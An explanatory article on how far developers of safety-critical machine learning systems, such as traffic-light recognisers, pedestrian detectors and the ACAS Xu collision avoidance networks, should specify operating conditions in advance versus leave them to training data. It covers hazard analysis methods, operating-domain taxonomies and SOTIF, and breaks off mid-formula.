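# How detailed should requirements be for safety-critical machine learning systems?

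## What has to be decided, and why neither extreme works

A machine learning component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Companies put these components into cars, medical devices and factory equipment, where a wrong output can injure someone. Before training starts, developers have to decide which operating conditions people will analyse and write down, and which the model will have to learn from the data.

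A driverless vehicle might have a component that takes a camera image of a traffic light and returns green, yellow or red. Its developers could require it to work by day and by night, and in sun, cloud, light rain, heavy rain, snow and fog. Three colours, two times of day and six kinds of weather give 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 combinations, few enough for a team to check that it has images of every one. But signals can also be horizontal or vertical, they stand at different heights and on different kinds of road, and late in the day the sun may be right behind them. The developers could add each of these differences to the list or leave it out. The list of colours, times and weather comes from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021), a non-binding guide by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The guideline offers the list as an illustration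 and warns that it is not complete enough for real use.

### How training lets a condition go unnoticed

Suppose a programmer wrote the recogniser by hand. The first version might look for a bright red disc in the upper half of the image. The programmer would have to choose a brightness threshold, and might well find that no single threshold works at both noon and midnight. In that case, they would write separate rules for day and night. Fog would require another rule, or at least a decision that the rule for cloudy weather is good enough.

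To train the model, the developers collect images of signals, people label each image with the right colour, and a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. The developers then test the model on images that they held back. No one has to state how darkness or fog changes the appearance of a red lamp. If the collection contains no fog, training still finishes without an error.

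According to AIST, developers of ordinary software come to understand each real-world detail the software depends on at some point between the first analysis and the coding, and they write it into the program as a branch or a formula. In a learned component, details below a certain size are only implicit in the training data. This removes the analysis that programmers used to do while coding, so AIST concludes that analysis at the start of the design matters more than it did before. The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of ordinary development, since programmers forget conditions too, but writing a rule gives them a chance to remember in a way that training a model does not.

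Developers choose machine learning partly because they don't have to write detailed instructions for every minor condition. AIST counts this among the technique's biggest benefits and adds that the learned version sometimes performs better than one that people write.

### Requirements, situations and attributes

A requirement is a written statement of what the system or a component must achieve, and under what conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It gives an example for an autonomous car: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detection component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

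The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work safely. For the vehicle with the traffic-light recogniser, it might be the public roads of Tokyo at any hour and in any season. A situation is a specific combination of conditions that the system may encounter there, such as a red signal on a rainy night. An attribute is a dimension along which situations differ, such as weather, and an attribute value is one of its settings, such as fog.

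Developers do not list every kind of variation as an attribute. The developers of the recogniser, for instance, may leave out the paint colour of the signal housing and rely on a varied collection of images instead. Such variation is left to learning, meaning that it reaches the model only through the data. The data then serve as part of the specification, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) even suggests that developers could regard training data as detailed requirements on the component's behaviour. The level of detail of an analysis is the number of attributes that the developers write down, how finely they divide the values, and how many combinations they track.

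### A correct specification can rest on a false assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, separated three kinds of statement that developers easily run together. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply their scheme to machine learning. Domain assumptions, D, describe the environment as it is regardless of the machine. The specification, S, prescribes what the machine must do. The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true once the machine is running. The developers' task is to make the following relation hold:

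D, S ⊨ R

In words: whenever the assumptions are true and the machine does what the specification prescribes, the requirement is met.

Bennaceur and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a car that brakes at pedestrian crossings. The requirement R is that pedestrians can cross safely. The specification S is that the perception component reports every visible crossing and the car brakes at every crossing reported. The domain assumptions D include the crossing being visible. If snow covers the markings, the car still meets S, but it drives over the hidden crossing without slowing down. Engineers who test the component against S will find no fault, because it still reports every visible crossing. D and S together still imply R, but D is now false, so meeting S no longer guarantees safety.

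Bennaceur and colleagues point out that learned components make this kind of failure harder to foresee, because much of S is never written (the behaviour comes from data) and much of D is tacit. One tacit assumption is that the training images resemble those the camera will capture. To look for false assumptions, they built an automated braking system in a driving simulator and used a search program to vary the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. The car failed to brake properly for some children, who appear small in the image, for some pedestrians who crossed from left to right, and in some bad weather. Most teams would think to list weather as an attribute, but far fewer would think to list the direction in which a pedestrian walks.

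A team that finds such a failure can change the system to handle it (S), restate what people need (R), or write down the hidden assumption and accept a narrower operating domain (D). Bennaceur and colleagues took a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the limits of the domain needed to be stated. They do not claim that their search finds every failure. It varies only the properties of the world that someone has already included, so it cannot by itself find failures that depend on a property nobody has thought of.

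### The dilemma as AIST states it

According to section 6.1 of AIST's guideline, if developers overlook a situation during the early analysis, they have few chances to notice the error while they collect data, train and test. The malfunction is then likely to appear for the first time in the final system test in a real environment, or in operation. AIST also describes the opposite extreme: if developers analyse all possible situations down to minute differences, they can implement the result as ordinary software, and machine learning brings no advantage.

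There are few chances to catch an omission, largely because test data are collected from the same list of requirements as training data. A team that forgets snow lists 30 combinations for the traffic-light recogniser instead of 36. It collects training and test images for only those 30, and may get excellent results on all of them without ever training or testing the recogniser on snow.

A random sample of real driving images would contain some snow, but too little for failures on snow to lower overall accuracy much. If Tokyo has one or two snowy days a year, as AIST assumes, 10,000 images spread evenly over the year would include about 27 to 55 from snowy days. A model that misread all of these and got everything else right would still score above 99.4 per cent. Someone who checked the results for snow separately would see the failure, but to do that they would need to have listed snow as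 an attribute value.

At the other extreme, very detailed requirements produce too many combinations of conditions. AIST also describes a component that predicts a shop's sales, with five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a local event or none. Even this toy example has 5 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 1,400 combinations. (The first edition gives 700; the Japanese fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), gives the correct figure.) Real systems may have ten or more attributes, and AIST expects that they will often have between ten thousand and a million combinations. Even a million combinations would cover only the listed attributes, at the level of detail the developers chose for each one.

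AIST argues from how projects run and reports no measurements of how often teams overlook situations or how late they discover them. Its claim about late discovery is still hard to dispute when training and test data come from the same list. Its claim about complete analysis is more open to doubt, because a person might list every condition in which a red lamp must be recognised and still be unable to write the rule that recognises it. The difference between listing conditions and writing a rule matters when choosing between programming and learning, because *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) bases that choice mainly on whether developers can specify the safety requirement completely. AIST's practical conclusion does not depend on this difference. Nobody can analyse everything in advance for the applications in question, so developers have to set a level of detail,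 which AIST describes as deciding what people need to analyse and what the system should acquire through machine learning.

### One idea under two names

The argument appears under different headings in different editions because AIST renamed the quality property it belongs to. In the first edition (Japanese, June 2020; English, February 2021), the property is called "sufficiency of requirement analysis", although the text already uses "problem domain analysis" in places. For the second edition (July 2021), AIST sorted its quality properties into lettered groups and renamed some of them, and this one became A-1, "sufficiency of problem domain analysis". The English third edition, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), uses the new heading, but the argument is nearly unchanged and parts of the text still use the old name.

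The fourth edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from December 2023, keeps both the name and the dilemma, now in section 7.2. It has so far appeared only in Japanese, and the English version was still listed as forthcoming in August 2026. Its main change here is a new property, A-0, which comes before A-1 and covers the causes and structure of the problem. For safety, AIST recommends that developers identify risks at this step with established methods, such as those in the functional safety standards IEC 61508-1 and ISO 26262. Under this approach, developers begin with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm and for their causes, and then derive the list of attributes from it.

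The newer name suits the content better. In Zave and Jackson's terms, "requirement analysis" suggests studying R, what people want from the system, but most of the work AIST describes under this heading concerns D, the world in which the system will operate.

### Rare events and the appeal of saying little

Developers short of time will usually write too little. In a short note in the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues explain that people in machine learning often see requirements as already encoded in the data, which makes a loose specification attractive. They add that for rare events such as safety incidents, this looseness "poses a significant assurance challenge". Developers must still show, by testing against concrete safety requirements, that the system controls the risk of those events, and they can't do so if they haven't written any.

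The same guidance also gives reasons to doubt that everything can be specified. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend and what the explicit requirements contain when a learned component takes over perception and decisions from an accountable person. They consider it very hard to formalise a credible set of concrete requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that precise requirements for object recognition are extremely difficult to write with current methods because the range of possible inputs is so large. For the whole system, developers may have to make do with informal wording such as "always yield to traffic on the left".

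The AMLAS guidance uses a medical example to show how developers can overlook an attribute of the data that no requirement mentions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model to detect acute kidney failure and reported very high accuracy. A later analysis found that 93.6 per cent of the patients in the training data were male, although doctors would use the model for women as well. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the developers should have written an explicit requirement on the balance between the sexes in the data. If developers can overlook a gap that affects half of all prospective patients, they can more easily overlook a situation that arises on two days a year.

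Collecting more data of the same kind is a very inefficient way to cover rare events. AIST calculates that if an event occurs once in a million inputs and the model needs 100 examples of it, a data set that keeps the natural proportions has to contain 100 million items, which few projects could accept. A team can instead deliberately collect or synthesise rare examples so that they make up a larger share of the data than they do in real life, but it can do this only for situations that someone has identified.

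Naming situations also helps developers interpret gaps in the data. A collection of Tokyo street images may contain no snow in either July or April. AIST says developers may rule out summer snow there, but it treats spring snow as a rare situation that the system has to handle. The two gaps look the same in the data, so only someone who knows the climate and the system's purpose can tell which one is a defect.

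AIST therefore has developers decide, for each candidate attribute, whether to manage it explicitly or leave it to learning. They weigh the risk attached to the attribute's values and the kind of application, and can also use trial runs with an early model to inform the choice. AIST sorts the candidates into kinds, from differences that change the correct output to differences that software can generate mechanically, and requires a more thorough analysis where a failure would do more harm. Developers still have to check later that the data vary enough along any attribute they leave to learning. For the traffic-light recogniser, if they leave the paint colour of the housing to learning, they have to make sure that the images come from more than one city.

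## Deciding which functions to program and which to learn

A team has to decide whether a function needs machine learning before it decides whether to list fog as a condition. Programmers who write the function as ordinary code have to think about each condition the code depends on, so fewer conditions go unnoticed.

### A gate before the use of learning

Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo proposed a formal step for this choice in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and drafted new ones where the standard did not fit learned components. One of these proposals, MLIN1, is a "decision gate" that is not part of the standard. For each safety requirement, developers must assess whether only a learned component can meet it or whether a programmed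 one could do so acceptably. If a programmed component would be acceptable, they must use one.

The main criterion is whether developers can specify the requirement completely. Salay and Czarnecki define a complete specification as one that admits exactly one output for every legal input. A requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres can't be specified completely, because nobody can state the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. They consider a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 metres completely specifiable, because engineers can combine laser and radar sensors with conventional signal processing. This slightly overstates the case, since someone still has to decide how large an obstacle must be and whether spray from a lorry counts, but people can settle such questions and record the answers as thresholds.

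The practical reason to prefer programming is that machine learning can rule out many of the methods ISO 26262 recommends for verification (inspecting code, for example) and testing. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and calculated what share stays usable when either the specification or a readable implementation is missing. With a readable implementation but no specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain. With a specification but no readable implementation, the shares are 26 per cent for verification and 97 per cent for testing. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no figures for that case, but the shares cannot exceed 26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing.

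### Making the learned part smaller

If only some of a component's requirements fail the test, developers can use machine learning for those and program the rest. For a component that has to detect both obstacles and pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that programmers write the obstacle detection and only the pedestrian detection comes from training. Both requirements still apply, so the car loses no function. However, the developers now have a second piece of software, and they need a rule for cases in which the two parts disagree, such as when the programmed part reports an obstacle and the model reports an empty road. Splitting the component also doesn't make the pedestrian requirement any easier to assure.

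Developers can sometimes avoid the learned part by replacing the requirement with a stricter one that they can specify. For example, every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this only where the system still works acceptably under the stricter requirement. Avoiding all obstacles is enough if the purpose is to avoid pedestrians, but not if the car is bound to hit one of two obstacles, because the software then has to identify which one is a person.

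Stricter requirements also cause problems in everyday driving. A car that treats all obstacles alike brakes as hard for an empty cardboard box as for a child, and its software has no basis for predicting that the child might step off the kerb. For the traffic-light recogniser, the stricter requirement would be to stop at every signal, whatever its colour. A programmer could implement that with a map, but the car would never get through a junction with traffic lights.

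Developers can also save effort by identifying which outputs matter for safety. An object detector may return a box around each object and a label identifying it. If only the box is critical to safety, Salay and Czarnecki would not require the labels to be developed as rigorously. The developers would then have to make sure that no other part of the car uses the labels to control braking.

### Listing the conditions and writing the rule

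AIST holds that a complete analysis of all situations would leave machine learning with no advantage. Whether this is right depends on what the analysis produces. According to *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, engineers would ideally design a component from a clear input domain and a clear relation between inputs and outputs. A list of operating conditions describes the input domain, but to write a program, developers also need the relation, a rule that gives the right output for each input.

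A team could list every kind of weather, road and lighting in which a car will drive and still be unable to program a pedestrian detector, because the list doesn't explain which patterns of pixels are people. Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define, as a working group of engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries found. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) starts with a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. It then tries "person", which the dictionary defines as "human", but this doesn't help. The paper concedes that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but the weakness matters more when the component receives only an image.

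Formal notation does not remove the difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki write a logical formula that defines a standing person as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. To check an image against the formula, a programmer would need a complete definition of a leg in terms of pixels, and none exists.

So AIST's claim fails for perception if "complete analysis" means a complete list of conditions. It is closer to true if the analysis covers every individual input, because a list of all possible inputs and their correct outputs is itself a rule that a program can follow by looking up the answer. Such a list is infeasible for images, since a grey picture of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Engineers can produce the list for a function with a few numerical inputs, and in at least one case they did and then trained neural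 networks anyway.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: learning from a complete table

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories for horizontal manoeuvres: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses based on seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, the two speeds and the previous advisory. Engineers divided these quantities into steps and used an optimisation method to calculate a table of scores for every advisory in every resulting state. The system issues the advisory with the best score, so the table fixes one output for each state.

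Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes, which was too large for the aircraft. Engineers had already cut it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each, but it still needed over 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version under 120 megabytes, which they considered small enough for existing computers. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of the states.

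That network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each responsible for part of the table. In simulated encounters, the first set of small networks was less safe than the table, with about 185 near mid-air collisions per million encounters against 147. The researchers traced the problem to features of the training data, including a penalty that made the scores jump abruptly, which a network of limited size reproduces badly. They removed the penalty from the data, added it back to the networks' output, and corrected how training identified the best advisory. The collision figure then fell to 145, practically the same as the table's. The final networks gave fewer alerts but reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often.

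Average results of this kind can hide dangerous states. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether the networks' advisories could lead to one from a safe distance. They found encounters that ended in a collision even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

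*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states that call for no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. These tables use a finer grid than the one in the 2018 paper, which may explain part of the gap, since Julian and colleagues had measured 90 to 94 per cent agreement on turns for their single large network. Still, the networks err most often in the states that call for a turn, which are the ones the system was built to handle.

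The table can also be made to fit without learning. Boniol and colleagues stored the advisories as decision diagrams, which merge identical parts of a table so that the computer keeps each part only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with exactly the same advisory in every state. Some of this saving comes from discarding the scores, which the networks keep. ACAS Xu combines the scores for several aircraft to find the best manoeuvre, so without them the diagrams can handle only one intruder at a time.

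A complete specification helps even when engineers use a network, because they can check the network against it everywhere. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified open-source relatives of the system. They ran a trained network on every state in the grid, found the errors (at most 3 per cent of states in their best designs) and stored the correct answers in a small table that the software consults first. The network and table together fit into the memory of current avionics and give the specified advisory at every grid point. This is not guaranteed between grid points, and the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states. Engineers could not check a pedestrian detector this way, because there is no table of correct answers to compare it with.

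ACAS Xu therefore shows that learning can have some merit for compression after a complete analysis. This is compatible with MLIN1, under which the test is whether a programmed component would be acceptable. A table that does not fit into the aircraft is not acceptable. By 2026, the exact diagrams had weakened this argument for learning in encounters with a single intruder.

A more basic limitation is that the table, though a complete specification (S in Zave and Jackson's terms), still had to be checked against the requirements (R). Boniol and colleagues tested it against ten properties that earlier researchers had formulated for the networks, such as which way to turn in a given encounter, and four failed in at least one of the five tables.

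### When data take the place of written requirements

No such table exists for perception, so examples have to take its place. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Delseny and colleagues count the data set as part of the specification, since data may be the only way to express what the component should do. They therefore require it to meet the standards that engineers apply to written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and to be representative of the real environment.

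In ordinary programming, a programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a file that the computer can run but people can hardly read. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) repeat an analogy from earlier research in which training is like compilation, the data are part of the source code, and the trained model is the compiled file. To get different behaviour, developers change the data and train again.

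The most important difference for safety between source code and a training set is that code also covers inputs no programmer has seen. A rule such as "if the distance is below 10 metres, brake" applies to every distance, while a training set contains only its own examples. Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is always incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent future inputs. They also argue that success in training doesn't prove a model correct, since it shows only that the model fits the examples.

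The first loss is that people can no longer read what the component should do. A new engineer can look up how a pedestrian detector should treat someone on a scooter if the requirement is written down. With only a collection of 100,000 images, the engineer would have to find the scooters, see how people labelled them and hope the labels are consistent. The data may also contain requirements that nobody intended. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier for wolves and huskies that relied on snow in the background. If most of the wolves in a collection stand in snow, the examples support the rule "snow means wolf" as strongly as they support any rule about the animal.

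Learned functions are also harder to review. Programmers routinely read each other's code, but Vogelsang and Borg note that neither code review nor exhaustive coverage testing carries over to trained models. Reviewers can inspect images and labels instead, and they will find mistakes such as a red signal labelled green. They are much less likely to notice a missing kind of image, because nothing they look at shows its absence.

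Finally, developers lose much of the traceability that safety standards rely on. In a conventional project, an engineer can trace a hazard to a safety goal, then to a software requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Mattioli and colleagues, in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, observe that training data make this difficult. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair, no line of code contains the fault, and the engineers can rarely tell which images would have prevented it. They can restore part of the chain by writing requirements for the data, for instance that the collection must include wheelchair users by day and by night, but only for cases they have thought of.

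### End-to-end driving models

Everything so far assumes that engineers first divide a system into components with defined tasks. Salay and Czarnecki state this assumption and exclude end-to-end systems, in which a model learns the whole relation between sensor inputs and driving commands. In such a system, pedestrian detection is not a separate component, so it cannot pass or fail the gate. Several developers of automated cars have moved toward end-to-end systems.

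Tesla used to build its software from separate modules because they were easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said the company moved away from them because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. When a car approaches an obstacle, for example, it can brake early and gently, brake late and hard, or go around, and people judge these options by comfort, courtesy and risk at once. According to the trade news site Teslarati, Elluswamy also sees an advantage in training one network from the controls back to the sensors, because this optimises the entire system together. The British company Wayve, which trains a single model for the whole driving task, argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities.

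Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved partly towards learned functions. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry at first relied on specialised modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights, an approach it calls impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models, so that the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that one cannot "just enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver".

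Dolgov's remark explains why Waymo's programmers no longer choose which facts the software records about each object, such as a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal. The model learns a richer description instead. This is a good reason to have a model learn the relation between inputs and outputs, but it isn't a reason to stop listing the conditions of use, such as the weather and roads in which the car will operate.

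The main objection to a single network is that engineers cannot see why it fails. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end systems as simpler in structure, with fewer components, but lists their lack of interpretability as a significant problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most published work offers better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate. Mobileye questions in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* whether one network is sufficient or necessary for the task. Waymo and Mobileye both sell a different design, just as Tesla and Wayve have an interest in presenting theirs as the future.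 None of these statements comes with a comparison of crash rates between the designs.

Engineers can train a system end to end and still inspect some of its intermediate outputs. The parts of the model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) pass learned signals to each other and are trained together, but the model also outputs objects and a map of the road in a form that engineers and other software can check. If engineers know that a pedestrian was present, they can check whether the list of objects includes one. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This shifts the boundary slightly back toward programmed functions, though the layer is itself partly learned. Even for systems that keep separate modules, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) expects current methods of assuring a car module by module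 to reach their limits in full autonomy.

The developers of an end-to-end model can still write requirements for the whole car, list the conditions in which it must meet them and test it in each one. But they learn less from each failed test. If a car with no intermediate outputs hits a dummy pedestrian in fog, the engineers know that fog is a problem, but not whether the model missed the dummy or detected it and braked too late.

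## Finding out which situations the system will meet

Engineers need to know which conditions to test a driverless car in, regardless of whether they program its functions, train them separately or train one model for everything. They can search for these conditions top-down, by starting from a harm and asking what could lead to it, or bottom-up, by looking through trial data and earlier incidents for conditions that caused trouble.

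### Working back from harm

In fault tree analysis, engineers write down an unwanted event and break it down into causes. For the vehicle with the traffic-light recogniser, the event might be "the car enters the junction on red". The brakes could fail, the driving software could ignore a correct report, or the recogniser could report green for a red signal. Any one of these is enough, so the engineers join them with an OR gate. They then break down each cause. The recogniser might report green because low sun makes an unlit green lamp appear to glow, or because it reads the signal for the neighbouring lane. The team can take candidate attributes from the lowest level of the tree, such as the position of the sun and the number of signals in view.

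Some causes do harm only in combination, and engineers join these with an AND gate. Suppose the car misses a red signal only if a lorry hides it and the car's map doesn't show it. If lorries hide one signal in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 10,000, both happen at one signal in 10 million if the two causes are independent. They are not independent near a building site, because lorries come and go and workers put up temporary signals. A team that multiplies the two figures will underestimate the risk and may never list building sites as a condition.

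*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) associates fault trees with accidents that begin with a broken component. It says that most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is meant to find these interactions. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car entering a junction while other traffic has priority. They then draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands each one gives, and ask how each command could be unsafe.

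In STPA, engineers check four possibilities for every command. With the command to brake, the driving software might fail to give it at a red signal, give it on green with a lorry close behind, give it too late, or cancel it before the car has stopped. The engineers then look for causes. Braking could be late because many LED signals flash on and off too quickly for people to notice. In bright sunlight, a camera's exposure is so short that it can capture an image while the lamp is off, and the recogniser correctly reports that no lamp is lit. If the driving software waits for several consistent reports, it brakes too late. Nothing has broken, so engineers who only ask what could break would probably miss this problem. Finally, the engineers write a constraint that rules out the unsafe command, for instance that the car must slow down at any signal with no lamp lit.

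In obstacle analysis, engineers negate each goal, and each assumption it depends on, and look for conditions that would make the negation true. In the pedestrian-crossing example of Bennaceur and colleagues, one assumption is that the crossing is visible. Engineers who negate it would look for anything that could stop the crossing from being visible, such as snow, worn paint or parked vans. Formally, an obstacle is a condition O that can occur in the operating domain and implies that requirement R fails (O ⇒ ¬R).

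Bennaceur and colleagues also use obstacles to interpret failures found in simulation. They analyse a failure further only if the situation is physically plausible and within the intended domain. For example, a simulator can place a pedestrian inside a wall, but no useful requirement would make a car brake for that pedestrian.

None of these methods produces a single correct result. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system and regards their disagreement as legitimate. AIST likewise describes the search for risk factors as mostly trial and error, and says that its quality is hard to measure and that only human experts can confirm it.

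### Checklists of operating conditions

Engineers who work back from harm find only the causes that occur to them, so they also go through published lists. For automated driving, the best known are ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, and PAS 1883, published by the British Standards Institution in 2020. Both are taxonomies that arrange operating conditions in a tree, from general headings down to specific features. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) summarises their contents under three headings: stationary elements such as road types and permanent signs, transient elements such as weather, lighting and traffic conditions, and moving elements such as pedestrians. A team can go through the tree and record for each branch whether the system has to cope with it, so a team that forgot snow would find it under weather.

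A general taxonomy is too coarse for some purposes. Ünal and colleagues took a subset of ISO 34503 and added concepts from their own development work. Their list excludes moving elements and still has 232 entries: 96 for scenery, 55 for road markings, 27 for signs, 12 for weather and 42 for conditions likely to cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. Even these 42 describe the environment without reference to a particular system. You can't tell from a general list of road conditions whether a flickering LED lamp is a problem, because that depends on the camera's exposure time.

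Taxonomies also leave out how conditions depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy of an operating domain, which contains the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which contains the relationships between them. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), consider many of these relationships almost impossible to define in advance, particularly where weather is involved.

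The vehicle's behaviour also matters, because rain affects a car following its lane differently from one turning across oncoming traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) therefore combines operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios, each with its own pass criteria.

### Starting from trials and incidents

For the bottom-up search, AIST recommends using existing hazard lists, analyses of earlier or similar systems, the knowledge of future users, and whatever developers notice when they train a trial model. AIST considers one of these lists, a generic NASA list of 25 kinds of hazard, a useful starting point for machines that work outdoors. If a company first runs a trial with human operators supervising the system and later runs it without them, it can also use what it learned from the trial in its analysis for unsupervised operation.

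AIST asks for both directions because they reveal different kinds of attribute. Top-down analysis finds differences that change the correct output or the risk, such as red versus green. Other differences don't matter to a person but may affect the model's output. For example, a horizontal traffic light means the same as a vertical one, so someone who works back from harm has little reason to list them separately. If a trial model trained mostly on vertical lights misreads horizontal ones, the team learns that it needs to distinguish them. People can also think of conditions that a trial misses, such as snow when the trial lasts only a few weeks in summer.

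Relying on trials this early carries a risk. Developers have to guess what the final model will look like to predict which differences will cause it to make errors, and AIST warns that a bad guess can distort the risk analysis. For example, a team might drop fog from its list because the trial model worked well in it, and then choose a smaller model that does not.

Incident reports have a different bias, which is that they under-represent catastrophic events. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) draws on ASRS, a voluntary reporting system in aviation. People can report only events that happened and that they noticed and survived. A team that used only such reports would learn most about the dangers that crews manage to handle. Fault trees help because engineers can start from a catastrophe that has never happened.

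Companies with vehicles on the road can also use their driving logs to find these situations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* proposes labelling each stretch of a log with the behaviour and the conditions, so that a company can see which combinations it has never recorded. The paper leaves this labelling to future work.

### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs although nothing is broken, because the intended function is inadequate for the situation. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It divides situations into four groups, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For the traffic-light recogniser, the groups might contain the following:

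| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red signal at noon in clear weather, which the team has tested | Low sun behind the signal, which the recogniser misread in a test |
| **Unknown** | An unusual housing colour that nobody considered and that has no effect | Flickering LED lamps, before anyone has noticed the problem |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. Analysis and testing turn an unknown hazard into a known one, which engineers then have to make safe. They could give the camera a longer exposure, combine several images, or exclude roads with flickering lamps from the operating domain. Once tests confirm that the change works, flickering lamps belong with the known situations that are not hazardous. A known situation can also become unknown again. If a supplier replaces the camera, the team no longer knows how the system behaves in front of an LED signal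 and has to test it again.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how developers derive tests from the standard. They define the operating domain and identify triggering conditions, which could make the system perform badly. They then combine each triggering condition with an operational situation, such as low sun with an approach to a junction, and test the system in the resulting scenario.

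A simulator can automate part of the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts with features such as clutter, hidden objects and narrow passages, and runs the navigation software in each one. If the navigation software violates a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as a previously unknown hazard. This can reveal combinations that nobody had thought of, but like the simulator search of Bennaceur and colleagues, it covers only elements that someone has modelled. Nobody can count the remaining unknown hazards, so it is hard to decide when to stop searching.

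### Calculating the operating domain from recorded data

Experts usually define the operating domain by hand early in a project. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate it from recorded data. They treat each record as a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as speed or altitude, and calculate a value between 0 and 1 for how well the existing records support a new point. Before this calculation, they merge records whose differences are too small for the measuring equipment to detect, so that a state is not counted thousands of times because an aircraft spent an hour in it.

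Around each remaining record xᵢ they place a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ [(d₁/w₁)² + (d₂/w₂)² + … + (dₙ/wₙ)²])

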